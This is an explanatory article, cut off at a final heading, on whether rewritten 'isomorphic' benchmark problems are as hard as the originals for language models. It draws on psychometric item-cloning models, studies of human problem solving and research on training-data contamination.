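# Whether isomorphic variants of reasoning problems measure the same ability in AI models

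## What is an isomorphic variant, and what would it mean for two problems to measure the same ability?

An isomorphic variant is a rewritten test problem meant to keep the original's structure and solution steps while changing surface details such as the names, numbers and story. Researchers use these variants to find out whether a language model works a problem out or repeats something from its training text. They compare the model's accuracy on the originals and the variants, and many take a drop in accuracy as a sign that the model had memorised part of the original test. That interpretation holds only if the variants are as hard as the originals and require the same ability. Specialists in educational testing, who produce cloned exam questions in large numbers, have studied this assumption for decades.

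Take a problem that a ten-year-old might meet at school:

> Maya buys 4 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 12 pencils. She gives 18 pencils to her class. How many pencils does she have left?

The answer is 4 × 12 − 18 = 30. Here are three rewritings.

- New names: Tendai buys 4 crates of limes. Each crate holds 12 limes. He gives 18 limes to his neighbours. How many limes does he have left?
- New numbers: Maya buys 37 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 48 pencils. She gives 589 pencils to her class. How many pencils does she have left?
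- An added clause: Maya buys 4 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 12 pencils. She gives 18 pencils, 6 of them red, to her class. How many pencils does she have left?

Most people would say the version with limes is the same problem. The version with 37 boxes requires the same two operations, but few children who can do 4 × 12 in their heads can do 37 × 48 without paper, and the subtraction (the answer is 1,187) involves borrowing. The red pencils don't change the arithmetic, but they add a fourth number to the text, and a pupil who has learned that every number in a school problem gets used will subtract it and answer 24.

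### Benchmarks and what models have already seen

A benchmark is a standard set of problems, called items, with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. One of its examples is GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems much like Maya's. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one.

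Developers train language models on vast amounts of internet text, including some benchmark items. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) describes several ways it can happen. A crawler may copy the benchmark's own files, or a blog post or teaching handout that reprints the questions with their solutions. Developers may tune a finished model on similar questions and answers, and occasionally someone adds test items on purpose to raise a score. The paper also reports web searches for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. In 13.8 percent of the searches, the results contained much of the question's wording together with the correct answer. This shows that some test answers are available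 online, but it is only indirect evidence that any model was trained on them.

*From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions. Each model scored higher on the questions it could reconstruct than on the others, by an average of 7.4 percentage points with answer choices and 14.5 points without them. But these are two different sets of questions, and a question about common textbook knowledge is probably easier both to reconstruct and to answer, so part of the difference may not come from memory of the test.

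Variants look like a way around this, because every rewritten item comes with its own original for comparison. The variant gap is accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on their variants: a model that solves 80 percent of the originals and 70 percent of the variants has a gap of 10 points. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RePro*, list paraphrase, substitution of numbers and changes to a problem's structure among the methods in use, all with the aim of weakening the cues that call up a memorised answer. A model that has merely stored Maya's problem together with the number 30 gets no help from its memory when there are 37 boxes. (The limes are a weaker probe. Their answer is still 30.)

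### Templates, radicals and incidentals

Exam boards started using cloned items because of a similar worry about leaks. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that once candidates pass an item around, it stops measuring what it used to, so a testing programme has to keep replacing its items. Gierl and Lai (2013), in *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*, cite estimates that a 40-item computer exam which adapts to the candidate and runs twice a year needs a bank of at least 2,000 items, each costing $1,500 to $2,500 when experts write them one at a time.

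The method that takes less work is to write a template, which test makers also call an item model. A template is a problem in which variables replace some of the names and numbers. The writer usually starts from one existing problem, the parent item, and decides which of its parts may vary. Maya's problem becomes "NAME buys A boxes of THINGS, each box holds B", and so on, and a computer fills in the variables. All the items that come from one parent or template form an item family, and its members are called clones. AI researchers use templates too, most prominently in GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns GSM8K items into templates.

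Test makers call a feature of an item a radical if changing it should alter the item's difficulty, and an incidental if it is a surface feature that can change without affecting difficulty. Gierl, Zhou and Alves (2008), in *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering*, illustrate the distinction with a Grade 6 problem in which pupils find the side length of Ann's square lawn from the total cost of planting it and the price per square metre. Changing the sums of money is incidental and produces clones that should be about equally hard. Changing the square to a circle, and the side to a radius, is radical because pupils then need a different area formula.

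Both definitions depend on what test makers expect. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* (2026), an article in a psychometrics journal, describes incidentals as characteristics that test makers *assume* to have no influence on difficulty. Whether a feature is actually incidental or radical depends on the values used and on who is taking the test. For a schoolchild, changing the number of boxes in Maya's problem from 4 to 5 surely doesn't affect the difficulty, but changing it to 37 surely does. The numbers in an original problem are also often chosen for a reason. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a competition that bans calculators, where the numbers in each problem keep the arithmetic simple. New numbers that ignore this will tend to make clones harder. A clone has drifted when its difficulty changes against its maker's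 intention or when it comes to require other skills. Test makers have statistical models of item families that allow for such drift.

Test makers and AI researchers use "isomorphic" and "variant" differently. Gierl and his co-authors call items from a template "isomorphic" when the item writer wants them to be similar in difficulty, and "variants" when the writer wants the difficulty to differ. To a test maker, then, "isomorphic variant" is close to a contradiction. AI researchers use "isomorphic" for a shared structure and "variant" for any rewriting, so their phrase implies nothing about difficulty, although readers can easily assume it does.

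### What a score measures

A test's construct is the ability it is meant to measure. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of that ability. Peh and colleagues, following the psychologist Samuel Messick, stress that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the test itself, so the same set of problems can support one claim but not another. A major threat to validity is what Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance, which is differences in scores that come from something other than the target ability.

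Bean and colleagues report that GSM8K's creators attributed the difficulty of its problems to reading comprehension and logical reasoning, recognised arithmetic as a possible confounder, and gave their own model a calculator. On that view of the construct, the long multiplication in 37 × 48 is irrelevant to what GSM8K is meant to measure, though it would be central to a test of arithmetic. Contamination is also construct-irrelevant, but it can raise scores on the originals through memory, even if the model lacks the skill, whereas harder arithmetic can lower scores on the variants. Either effect widens the variant gap, and we can't tell from the size of the gap which one caused it.

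### Four meanings of "the same problem"

People who call two items the same problem may mean that the items share a formal structure, are equally hard, require the same skills, or rank test takers in the same order. Maya's problem and its rewritings share a formal structure but can differ in the other three ways.

Their shared structure is a × b − c. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *IsoSci*, give the structural claim an exact form for science problems. Two problems from different sciences form an isomorphic pair if they have the same type of structure, if each formula or fact that one of them requires has a counterpart in the other, with no overlap between the two lists, and if swapping every such piece of knowledge for its counterpart turns the one solution into the other. In one of their pairs, the first problem asks for the pressure of a gas, given its amount, temperature and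 volume. Its partner asks for the pH of a weak acid, given a concentration and a dissociation constant. Both solutions consist in recalling a formula, substituting the values and computing. Yet the gas needs only multiplication and division while the acid needs a square root and a logarithm, and plenty of students know one formula and not the other. (The different knowledge is deliberate, because the benchmark's purpose is to separate knowledge from reasoning.)

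Difficulty is a matter of how solvers fare. In item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that models each answer separately, an item's difficulty is the level of ability at which a test taker has an even chance of solving it. Its discrimination is how sharply it separates stronger test takers from weaker ones. The standard model with both quantities, which Peh and colleagues set out, is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

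where θ is the test taker's ability, b the item's difficulty and a its discrimination. Suppose that a is 1 and that a model's ability is 1. On an item of difficulty 0 it succeeds 73 percent of the time. On a clone that has drifted to a difficulty of 0.5, it succeeds 62 percent of the time. That is a gap of 11 points, with the ability unchanged and no memory involved anywhere.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, describe models that tie each item to the skills it requires. The sum 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction, and in the strict version of such a model, a test taker who lacks either skill can succeed only by chance or by a shortcut. For Maya's original problem, the skills might be reading the story, choosing the operations and doing small sums. The version with 37 boxes adds long multiplication, and the version with red pencils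 adds ignoring an irrelevant number. Equal difficulty would not show that two versions require the same skills. The two harder versions could easily produce the same percentage of correct answers, although one is harder because of its arithmetic and the other because of its distracting clause.

Variants can also change how models rank. For example, model A might multiply large numbers reliably but tend to use every number in the text, while model B ignores stray numbers but makes mistakes in long multiplication. Both solve the original, but A does better on the variant with 37 boxes and B does better on the one with red pencils. By contrast, a clone that is harder for everyone by the same amount keeps the test takers in order and may be a perfectly good measure of the same ability, but it still produces a variant gap. It also fails a stricter standard used by testing specialists, measurement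 invariance, which holds when test takers of equal ability have equal chances on an item, whichever group they belong to or version they receive. When invariance fails on a particular item, so that equally able groups have different chances of solving it, the failure is called differential item functioning, or DIF.

### From a gap to recall

A good deal of research on AI reasoning relies on this argument:

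1. The variants are equivalent to the originals: they are as hard, and they call on the same ability.
2. The model's accuracy falls on the variants.
3. So the model answered some of the originals by recall and not by reasoning.

Some authors explicitly treat lower scores on isomorphic variants as a sign that a model is not relying on reasoning alone. Reddy M and Karmakar write that "a purely reasoning-based model would show zero drop". *RepoReasoner* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about computer code, reports lower scores on rewritten code with the same logic and treats them as "confirming that memorization contributes to LLM success". For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles, which by their account change the details and solutions but preserve the reasoning structure. They also attribute the lower scores to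 memorised answers, but their evidence goes beyond the drop in scores, since some of the wrong answers were solutions to the original puzzles.

Other researchers have interpreted the same kind of observation differently. Abdaljalil and colleagues attribute success on one member of a pair and failure on the other to missing knowledge. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, class inconsistent performance across minor variations as a robustness problem. A model may also rely on something other than recall or reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses "memorization" only for the near-exact reproduction of a sequence that a model has seen before, which typically fails once the wording changes more than a little. It distinguishes this from comprehension, which survives rewording but relies on learned patterns of which words occur together,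 and it counts both as weaker than reasoning. A model could pass every version of Maya's problem using such patterns.

Step 1 is an empirical claim, so only solvers' results can show that it is true, whatever the author intended. Reddy M and Karmakar's own experiment, on about 100 MMLU questions, gives reason for doubt. It used plain paraphrases and also versions that describe the key person or thing through an associated event or property instead of naming it. Average accuracy over six models fell by 7.0 points on the descriptive versions, but solvers must first work out what the description refers to, and they may get that wrong. On the plain paraphrases the average fell by 5.1 points, though OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher than on the originals. With so few questions, chance alone can move a score by several points.

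Zhou and colleagues take unusual care over their rewritten problems but leave step 1 just as open. They instruct a language model to rewrite each item while preserving its mathematical structure, solution logic and difficulty. They then check that the new problem is clear and complete, that it has a feasible solution, and, using a computer-verified formal proof, that the reference answer is correct. None of these checks measures difficulty. A proof that Maya has 1,187 pencils left doesn't show how many solvers will reach that answer. Many of the models they tested lost accuracy on the rewritten problems, but some gained, often because the rewriting had clarified a condition, standardised the notation or made a problem less dependent on a diagram.

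## Does the same problem in a new guise stay equally hard for people?

How hard a problem is for people often changes with how it is presented. The best-known evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves three disks of different sizes among three pegs to get from one arrangement to another. The solver can move only one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. From 1974 onwards, the psychologists John Hayes and Herbert Simon published experiments in which people solved the same puzzle disguised as a story about monsters and globes.

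Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991) describe two such stories in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*. In Monster Move, three monsters pass globes to one another. In Monster Change, the monsters keep their globes but can make them larger or smaller. In both, the goal is for each monster to have a globe that matches its size.

| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Three disks | Three globes | Three monsters |
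| Three pegs | Three monsters | Three globe sizes |
| Move a disk to another peg | Pass a globe to another monster | Change the size of a monster's globe |
| Only the top disk on a peg can move | A monster with two globes can pass on only the larger | If two monsters' globes are the same size, only the larger monster can change its globe |
| No disk can go on top of a smaller one | No globe can go to a monster who holds a larger one | No monster can change its globe to the size that a larger monster holds |

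The order of sizes is reversed, so the smallest disk corresponds to the largest globe in one story and to the largest monster in the other. Otherwise the problems match exactly. Suppose the small and medium disks are on the left peg, the large disk is on the middle peg, and the solver wants to move the medium disk to the right. The small disk must move first, to the middle, because on the right it would block the medium disk. In Monster Change, the large and medium monsters both hold small globes, the small monster holds a medium one, and the medium monster wants a large one. The large monster must change its globe first, to medium, because the medium monster may not match the globe size of a larger monster. Each version has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible arrangements with the same legal moves between them, so any solution to one translates step by step into a solution to the others.

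People nevertheless took about twice as long to solve Monster Change as Monster Move, according to Kotovsky and Kushmerick. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tested a wider range of versions in "Why are some problems hard?" (1985). The hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original puzzle with disks and pegs. In the early experiments, people averaged less than two minutes on the Tower and half an hour on Monster Change, according to Lewis and Spoor's *Thinking With a Mouse* (1993).

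### Why monsters are harder than disks

The 1985 paper, whose account Kotovsky and Kushmerick summarise and develop, explains the difference in difficulty mostly by working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is thinking about. To check whether a move in Monster Move is legal, the solver compares two globes. People did this fairly quickly when one monster held both globes and more slowly when two different monsters held them, presumably because they had to remember one globe's size while looking at the other. In Monster Change they had to imagine the globe at its new size before comparing it with anything.

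The extra time per move was much too small to add up to half an hour. People spent most of the time in a first phase, in which they moved slowly, broke rules, and finished as far from the goal as they had started. Once they knew the rules well enough to plan two moves ahead, they solved the puzzle in the last minute or so, at about the same speed in every version. Kotovsky and Kushmerick built a computer simulation of this, with room for about five items in working memory. An unlearned rule takes up three or four places in Monster Move and four or five in Monster Change, while a learned rule takes up one. So the harder Monster Change rule can fill working memory before the solver starts planning. On this account, the versions differ mainly in how long people take to learn the rules, and after that they are about equally hard.

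Lewis and Spoor argue that memory was never the main source of difficulty. They had students solve the puzzles either on paper or on a screen, where they could click on a globe to change its size and see the result. Monster Change took about half as long on the screen. Lewis and Spoor doubt that memory explains this, because Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon had once given people model monsters with inflatable balloons for globes, which showed the current state of the puzzle at a glance, and the balloons had helped little. They think the problem is hard because solid objects don't normally change size, so people have no intuitive picture of what a move does. This is plausible, but only six people worked on paper, and the memory account would also predict that the screen helps, since solvers don't have to imagine the new size.

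*Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks* (Zhang and Norman, 1994) showed that the difficulty comes from the guise by changing how many of the rules people had to remember. Eighteen students each solved three versions of the same problem, all set in a restaurant. With oranges on plates, they had to remember all three rules. With doughnuts on poles, the poles enforced one rule, since nobody can lift a ring from under another. With full cups of coffee, stacking enforced two, because a small cup set on a larger one would spill the coffee. The more rules the objects enforced, the faster people finished and the fewer mistakes they made, although the difference between doughnuts and coffee could be chance. People put the smallest object in place first, which is a good strategy, in 16 of 18 games with the coffee, compared with 11 with the oranges and 10 with the doughnuts.

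People mostly don't notice that they are solving the same puzzle again. In *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000) gave 37 people twelve problems in each of three versions. Although all three were presented in the same style, people were still slowest on Monster Move and fastest on the Tower. Practice on one version generally made them faster on the next, but only two of the 37 could accurately describe what the versions had in common.

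### Rewording school problems

Ordinary arithmetic problems can become much harder or easier when only the wording changes. In *The Role of Understanding in Solving Word Problems*, Cummins, Kintsch and colleagues (1988) gave first-graders 18 types of one-step addition and subtraction problems, each as a story and as a bare calculation. Every child solved 6 − 2, but only 27 percent solved the matching story, in which Mary has 6 marbles, John has 2, and the child has to say how many fewer John has. The story was harder than the calculation for 14 of the 18 types and equally hard for the other four.

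Cummins and colleagues put much of this down to language, particularly phrases such as "altogether" and "more than". They asked the children to recall the problems as well as solve them, and children who solved a problem correctly also tended to recall its structure correctly. Many of the wrong answers were correct answers to the problem as the child had misunderstood it. A score on such a story therefore reflects both subtraction and reading, so a child who subtracts perfectly can still lose marks for misreading.

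Two stories about the same subtraction can differ greatly in difficulty. In a 1983 experiment, Hudson told nursery-school children that there were 5 birds and 3 worms. When he asked how many more birds there were than worms, 17 percent answered correctly. When he asked how many birds wouldn't get a worm, 83 percent did. The second wording lets a child pair off birds with worms and count the birds left over, without subtracting.

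For older students, the comparison between stories and symbols can go the other way. In *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, Koedinger and Nathan (2004) tested high-school algebra students. They wrote 96 problems about doughnuts, a lottery prize, a waiter's pay and a basketball, and put the same mathematics into three forms. In one story, Ted the waiter multiplies his hourly wage by the 6 hours he worked, adds $66 in tips and gets $81.90, and the student has to find the wage. The "word equation" leaves out the story and describes some number that, multiplied by 6 and increased by 66, gives 81.9. The third form is the equation x × 6 + 66 = 81.90. Each student had 18 minutes to solve eight problems without a calculator.

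In the first study, 76 students correctly answered 66 percent of the stories, 62 percent of the word equations and 43 percent of the equations. In a second study, 171 students correctly answered 70, 61 and 42 percent. Most of the 67 high-school teachers Nathan and Koedinger had surveyed earlier expected the stories to be harder than the equations. This is some reason to distrust an item writer's sense that rewording a problem hasn't changed its difficulty.

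The students' written work shows that they often did not use algebra on the stories. On problems like Ted's, where the unknown comes at the start, they worked backwards from the result half the time (subtracting the tips, then dividing by the hours) and wrote an equation only 5 percent of the time. When given the equation itself, they left it blank 32 percent of the time and worked backwards only 13 percent of the time. So if the test is meant to measure the ability to manipulate equations, Ted's story is a poor clone of x × 6 + 66 = 81.90, and would be even if students had found the two equally hard. Gros et al. (2024) likewise conclude from three experiments that the subject matter of a word problem affects how people reason about its arithmetic.

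### The selection task

Zhang and Norman mention the selection task, a well-known logic problem that Peter Wason introduced in 1966, among the problems whose difficulty depends on presentation. The solver sees four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The task is to pick the cards one must turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number can break the rule. Most people choose A and 4, or A alone.

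In another version, the cards represent four people in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The visible sides show beer, cola, 25 and 16. The rule is that anyone who drinks beer must be at least 18. Most people correctly check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old. The two problems have the same logical structure because both rules have the form "if P then Q" and the correct choice is P and not-Q.

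Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people are doing the same task in the two cases. Some think they are, and that familiar content, or everyday experience with permissions, helps them reason correctly. Others argue that the tasks differ. With the letters, the rule is a claim about the cards that may be false, and the solver has to find out whether it is. In the bar, the solver accepts the rule and only has to look for people breaking it. A sixteen-year-old with a beer breaks the rule without making it false. If they are right, "if P then Q" leaves out this difference, and success in the bar shows little about whether people can test a claim. The objection is hard to dismiss, because a shared formula shows that two problems are the same only if it captures everything the solver has to work out.

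### Names, numbers and wording

Reddy M and Karmakar's criterion is that a pure reasoner would show no drop in performance on variants. Nearly all the people in these experiments would fail it, though nobody suspects them of reciting memorised answers. Problems with the same structure can differ in difficulty even for people, whom we normally take as the model of reasoning, so a drop alone can't show that a solver wasn't reasoning.

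How far this excuses a language model depends on what the variant changed. Replacing one set of characters with another seems to affect people's performance very little. In the 1970s, several psychologists changed the missionaries and cannibals in a river-crossing puzzle to elves and men, and found no measurable effect on solution times or the pattern of moves. Zhang and Norman also expect swapping objects, such as balls for disks, to matter less than changing how people keep track of the rules. By this standard, a model that can solve Maya's problem with pencils but not with limes is behaving as people rarely do.

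Changing the numbers in a problem is a middle case. Koedinger and Nathan's students solved 72 percent of the whole-number problems and 46 percent of the decimal ones in the first study, and 67 against 54 percent in the second. But these students were beginners without calculators, and decimals made arithmetic errors more likely. An adult who can work out 4 × 12 − 18 will rarely fail on 5 × 11 − 17. If a model often does, the human experiments don't show that people have the same weakness.

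Changes of wording or format can cost people a great deal, though less as they become more practised. In a 1982 study of well-prepared college students, Mayer found that algebra word problems took about 15 seconds and the matching equations about 5, while the error rates, 7 and 4 percent, did not reliably differ. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would have registered almost no gap between the two formats. (The Tower of Hanoi results are also times. A time limit of ten minutes would have turned many of them into failures.)

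A change doesn't always fit neatly into one of these kinds, because numbers and stories can interact. Brazilian third-graders did much better when 3 × 40 was presented as a story about buying pencils than as a bare sum. American third-graders given the same materials did better on the stories only when the problems involved money and multiples of 25, the value of an American quarter in cents.

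## How do test makers model cloned items, and how far do clones drift?

An exam board that uses clones has to know how hard they are, because two people competing for the same university place may get different clones of one template. For more than fifty years, researchers in educational testing have measured how much clones differ and built statistical models that allow for the differences.

### From item forms to generated items

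The idea goes back to 1963, when Wells Hively proposed defining a mathematics test by rules for writing its items. He called such a rule an item form: a fixed sentence with blanks and a list of what may go into each blank. *The Comparability of the Statistical Characteristics of Test Items* (Meisner, Luecht and Reckase, 1993) gives the example of a linear equation, "If □x + □ = □, then x = ?". If each blank can hold any whole number from 2 to 20, the form produces 19 × 19 × 19 = 6,859 items.

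Durnin and Scandura criticized item forms in 1973 for grouping items by appearance, because items that look the same may need different methods. For example, 2x + 4 = 10 has the answer 3, but 7x + 20 = 3 has the answer −17/7, which a pupil who has never met negative numbers can't find. When Scandura instead grouped items by the elementary steps in their solutions, pupils' results were more consistent within each group.

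In 1968, Hively, Patterson and Page found that arithmetic tests they built from the same item forms were nearly interchangeable, with about the same averages and spreads. But they had "only moderate faith" in the individual forms as classes of equivalent items. Tests can be interchangeable even when clones of a single form differ in difficulty, because a pupil who gets a hard clone of one form may well get an easy clone of another, so the total score hardly changes.

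Today's templates descend from item forms. By 2013, Gierl and Lai listed generated items for abstract reasoning, mental rotation and word fluency, and for licensing exams in nursing, architecture and medicine. Some researchers had the computer write each clone during the exam, so nobody had tried it out beforehand. Even so, few working exams use generated items, according to *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory Grounded Automatic Item Generation*. The exceptions it cites include a low-stakes adaptive test and the admissions test that Sinharay and Johnson (2008) describe in *Use of Item Models in a Large-Scale Admissions Test*.

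### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Classical test theory, the older branch of psychometrics, concentrates on the test as a whole and treats its items as random replicates of one another. Item response theory gives each item its own difficulty instead. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

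As before, θ is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them. It is 73 percent when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88 percent when it is two units above, and 27 percent when it is one unit below. Each one-unit increase in the difference multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

The model leaves out many things that affect an answer, such as tiredness, guessing and a lucky choice of revision topic. *Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model* argues that no workable theory could name them all, so test makers should start from a simple idea of what happens, write items that fit it as well as they can, and then check whether the data support it.

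In the Rasch model, if one item is harder than another for one person, it is harder for everyone. The two-parameter model, given earlier, drops this restriction by multiplying (θ − b) by the item's discrimination a. Suppose an original item has a = 1 and its clone has a = 0.5, while both have a difficulty of 0. A strong solver with an ability of 2 succeeds on the original 88 percent of the time and on the clone 73 percent. A weak solver with an ability of −2 succeeds on the original 12 percent of the time and on the clone 27 percent. The strong solver therefore has a variant gap of 15 points and the weak solver a gap of −15, even though the two items have the same difficulty. For multiple-choice tests, a three-parameter model adds a minimum success rate to account for lucky guesses.

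Test makers estimate these numbers from the answers of real test takers, usually several hundred for each item. This process, called calibration, is one reason new items are expensive. Clones make calibration cheaper only if what a test maker learns about one clone also applies to other clones of the same item.

### Identical, unrelated or related siblings

Test makers can model an item family in three ways. The identical siblings model gives every clone the same parameters. The test maker calibrates one item, or pools the answers to all the clones, and uses the result for every clone the template produces. This takes the least calibration work, but the parameters are wrong to the extent that the clones have drifted.

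The unrelated siblings model gives each clone its own parameters, as if the items were unrelated. This is safe, but every clone needs several hundred answers of its own, and the test maker doesn't use the fact that 3 × 11 − 8 and 4 × 12 − 18 came from one template.

The related siblings model lies between the two. It treats each clone's difficulty as a random draw from a distribution that belongs to the family:

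$$b_i \sim N(\mu_f, \sigma_f^2)$$

The family mean μ is the difficulty of a typical clone, and the spread σ measures how far clones tend to differ from it. If σ is zero, all clones in the family are equally difficult. If σ is very large, knowing a clone's family gives almost no information about its difficulty. Glas and van der Linden (2003), in *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, presented the best-known version, the item cloning model, in which discrimination and guessing also vary within a family. For adaptive exams, they suggest choosing the family that best suits the candidate's estimated ability, then picking a clone from it at random. They tested this in simulations based on items from the Law School Admission Test.

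Suppose a family has a mean difficulty of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and 50 people have answered a new clone. Their answers alone put its difficulty at 0.9, with a standard error of about 0.3. The family mean is an equally uncertain estimate of the clone's difficulty, so the model averages the two and gets 0.45. If 800 people had answered and the result were still 0.9, the standard error would be under 0.08 and the model's estimate would be about 0.85. If nobody has answered a clone, its estimated difficulty is the family mean.

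In the version of the related siblings model in *Modeling Rule-Based Item Generation* (Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden, 2011), each radical adds a fixed amount to the family's mean difficulty, and the incidentals produce the random spread around it. For example, a second subtraction step might raise the mean difficulty of Maya's problems by 0.6 units, while the choice of pencils or limes would account for some of the spread. If the spread is large, one of the incidentals is probably a radical that the item writer overlooked. In *Items by Design*, Enright, Morley and Sheehan (1999) systematically varied the features of two families of word problems for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, to learn how each feature affected the items' statistics and whether this knowledge could replace some of the trial answers.

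### The family expected response function

To score a candidate, the exam board needs the chance that someone of a given ability will solve a clone from this family. Sinharay, Johnson and Williamson (2003), in *Calibrating Item Families and Summarizing the Results Using Family Expected Response Functions*, define this as the probability of a correct response to an item drawn at random from the family. For each level of ability, it is the average of the chances on all possible clones, weighted by how often the template produces them:

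$$P_f(\theta) = \int P(\text{correct} \mid \theta, a, b)\; p_f(a, b)\; da\, db$$

Suppose a family has three equally likely clones, with difficulties of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and a is 1 for each. A person with an ability of 1 solves them with probabilities of 0.82, 0.73 and 0.62. The family's value at that ability is their average, 0.724, which is slightly below the middle clone's 0.731. An exam board that treated the clones as identical would be nearly right about the family but off by about 10 percentage points on the easiest and hardest clones.

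If the difficulties are instead −2, 0 and 2, the same person succeeds with probabilities of 0.95, 0.73 and 0.27, an average of 0.65. For someone with an ability of −1, the average is 0.35, compared with 0.27 on the middle clone. Drift therefore flattens the family's curve, pulling average success rates towards 0.5 for both strong and weak test takers. Bejar, Lawless and colleagues (2003) explain in *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing* that a flatter curve means lower discrimination, so an exam made of such families measures ability less precisely.

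### How much clones differ in real exams

Meisner and colleagues wrote 16 computer algorithms, each for one kind of algebra, arithmetic or geometry item, and produced eight clones with each. They restricted the numbers so that clones from one algorithm would require nearly identical skills, and based the wrong answer choices on predictable mistakes, such as forgetting to multiply the second term in a bracket. In spring 1992 they placed the clones on eight versions of the ACT, an American college admissions test, with one clone from each algorithm on each version. The versions were distributed to comparable groups of students, and about 426 students answered each clone.

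For ten of the 16 algorithms, chance could plausibly explain the differences between clones. For the other six, the differences were too large, with 12 to 19 percentage points between the easiest and the hardest clone. With samples of this size, eight equally hard clones would typically spread over about 7 points by chance.

| What the student had to do | Correct answers, hardest to easiest clone | Suspected cause |
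|---|---|---|
| Add the two solutions of an equation such as x² + x − 12 = 0 | 45% to 59% | Harder if the middle coefficient was 1 |
| Find the smallest integer greater than, for example, √53 | 50% to 62% | Harder if the answer was 9 or 10 |
| Raise a $60 motel rate by 22 percent | 67% to 81% | None found |
| Find the slope of a line parallel to, for example, 2x + 3y = 3 | 47% to 62% | One harder clone, which had a repeated digit |
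| Find k if, for example, (x + k)² = x² + 48x + k² | 48% to 68% | One easier clone, in which 22 replaced the 48 |
| Choose a number that gives two equations infinitely many solutions | 27% to 40% | None found |

Few item writers would have predicted these causes. It makes sense that halving 22 is easier than halving 94, and that students overlook a coefficient of 1 because it isn't printed. But nobody could explain the motel rates, and the repeated digit may well be a coincidence. Meisner and colleagues planned a follow-up study to find out which patterns would recur. Because they were running 16 tests at once, they had set a strict threshold for significance. One algorithm, on dividing fractions, narrowly missed it, though its clones ranged from 57 to 71 percent.

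Even so, templates differed from one another much more than clones of one template did. Clones of the hardest template averaged 35 percent correct answers, and clones of the easiest averaged 76 percent. Once chance variation is removed, the study's analysis of variance implies a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points between templates and about 3 between clones of one template. Glas and van der Linden similarly summarize the earlier research, from Hively's onwards, as showing that clones vary much less within families than items do between families, but too much for a test maker to treat them as identical.

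Other tests mostly gave similar results. *An Analysis of Similarities in Item Functioning* looked at variants of verbal questions that the GRE had used in real exams. It found that analogies from the same family were very similar in difficulty, as were antonyms, and projected that scoring people on such variants would reduce precision by less than 10 percent. Chen, Zilles and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation on difficulty*, analysed two years of student answers to more than 300 question generators in four university science and engineering courses. In most cases, changing the numbers or other parameters had no significant effect on difficulty. This doesn't prove that the versions were equally hard, since too few students may have answered each one to detect a difference. Sinharay and Johnson (2005), in *Analysis of Data From an Admissions Test With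 Item Models*, offer several rough diagnostics and one rigorous one for measuring how alike items from the same template are.

Bejar and colleagues tested clones that a computer generated during the exam. They turned 147 GRE mathematics items into templates. In one item, test takers are given a map scale, such as 1 centimetre to 30 kilometres, and decide whether two cities 2,000 kilometres apart are more or less than 60 centimetres apart on the map. The template allows scales of 30, 60 or 90, distances of 2,000 or 4,000, and either metric units or miles and inches. It adjusts the 60 so that the correct answer stays the same. Experienced test writers reviewed sample clones and rejected templates whose clones seemed to vary a lot in difficulty.

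Then 243 volunteers who had already taken the GRE sat an experimental test in which 14 to 21 of the 28 items were fresh clones. Their scores correlated at 0.87 with their earlier GRE scores, as high as the correlation between two sittings of the real exam, so clones ranked people about as well as ordinary items did. But the volunteers' average score fell from 718 to 693. Bejar and colleagues suggest that people with high scores tend to do worse on a second attempt, and that people try less hard when nothing is at stake. Both explanations are reasonable, but the clones may also have been a little harder than their parents. The experiment can't rule that out, because the scoring assumed they weren't harder.

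A second part of the study gave each volunteer one of three fixed test forms, built from the same 20 templates with different clones. The difficulties of corresponding clones correlated at 0.80 to 0.88 across the forms, and average response times were also close. Bejar and colleagues conclude that the clones were highly equivalent. But only about 90 people took each form, enough to rule out large drift but too few to detect a shift of the size that Meisner and colleagues found for their worst templates.

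### Nursing questions

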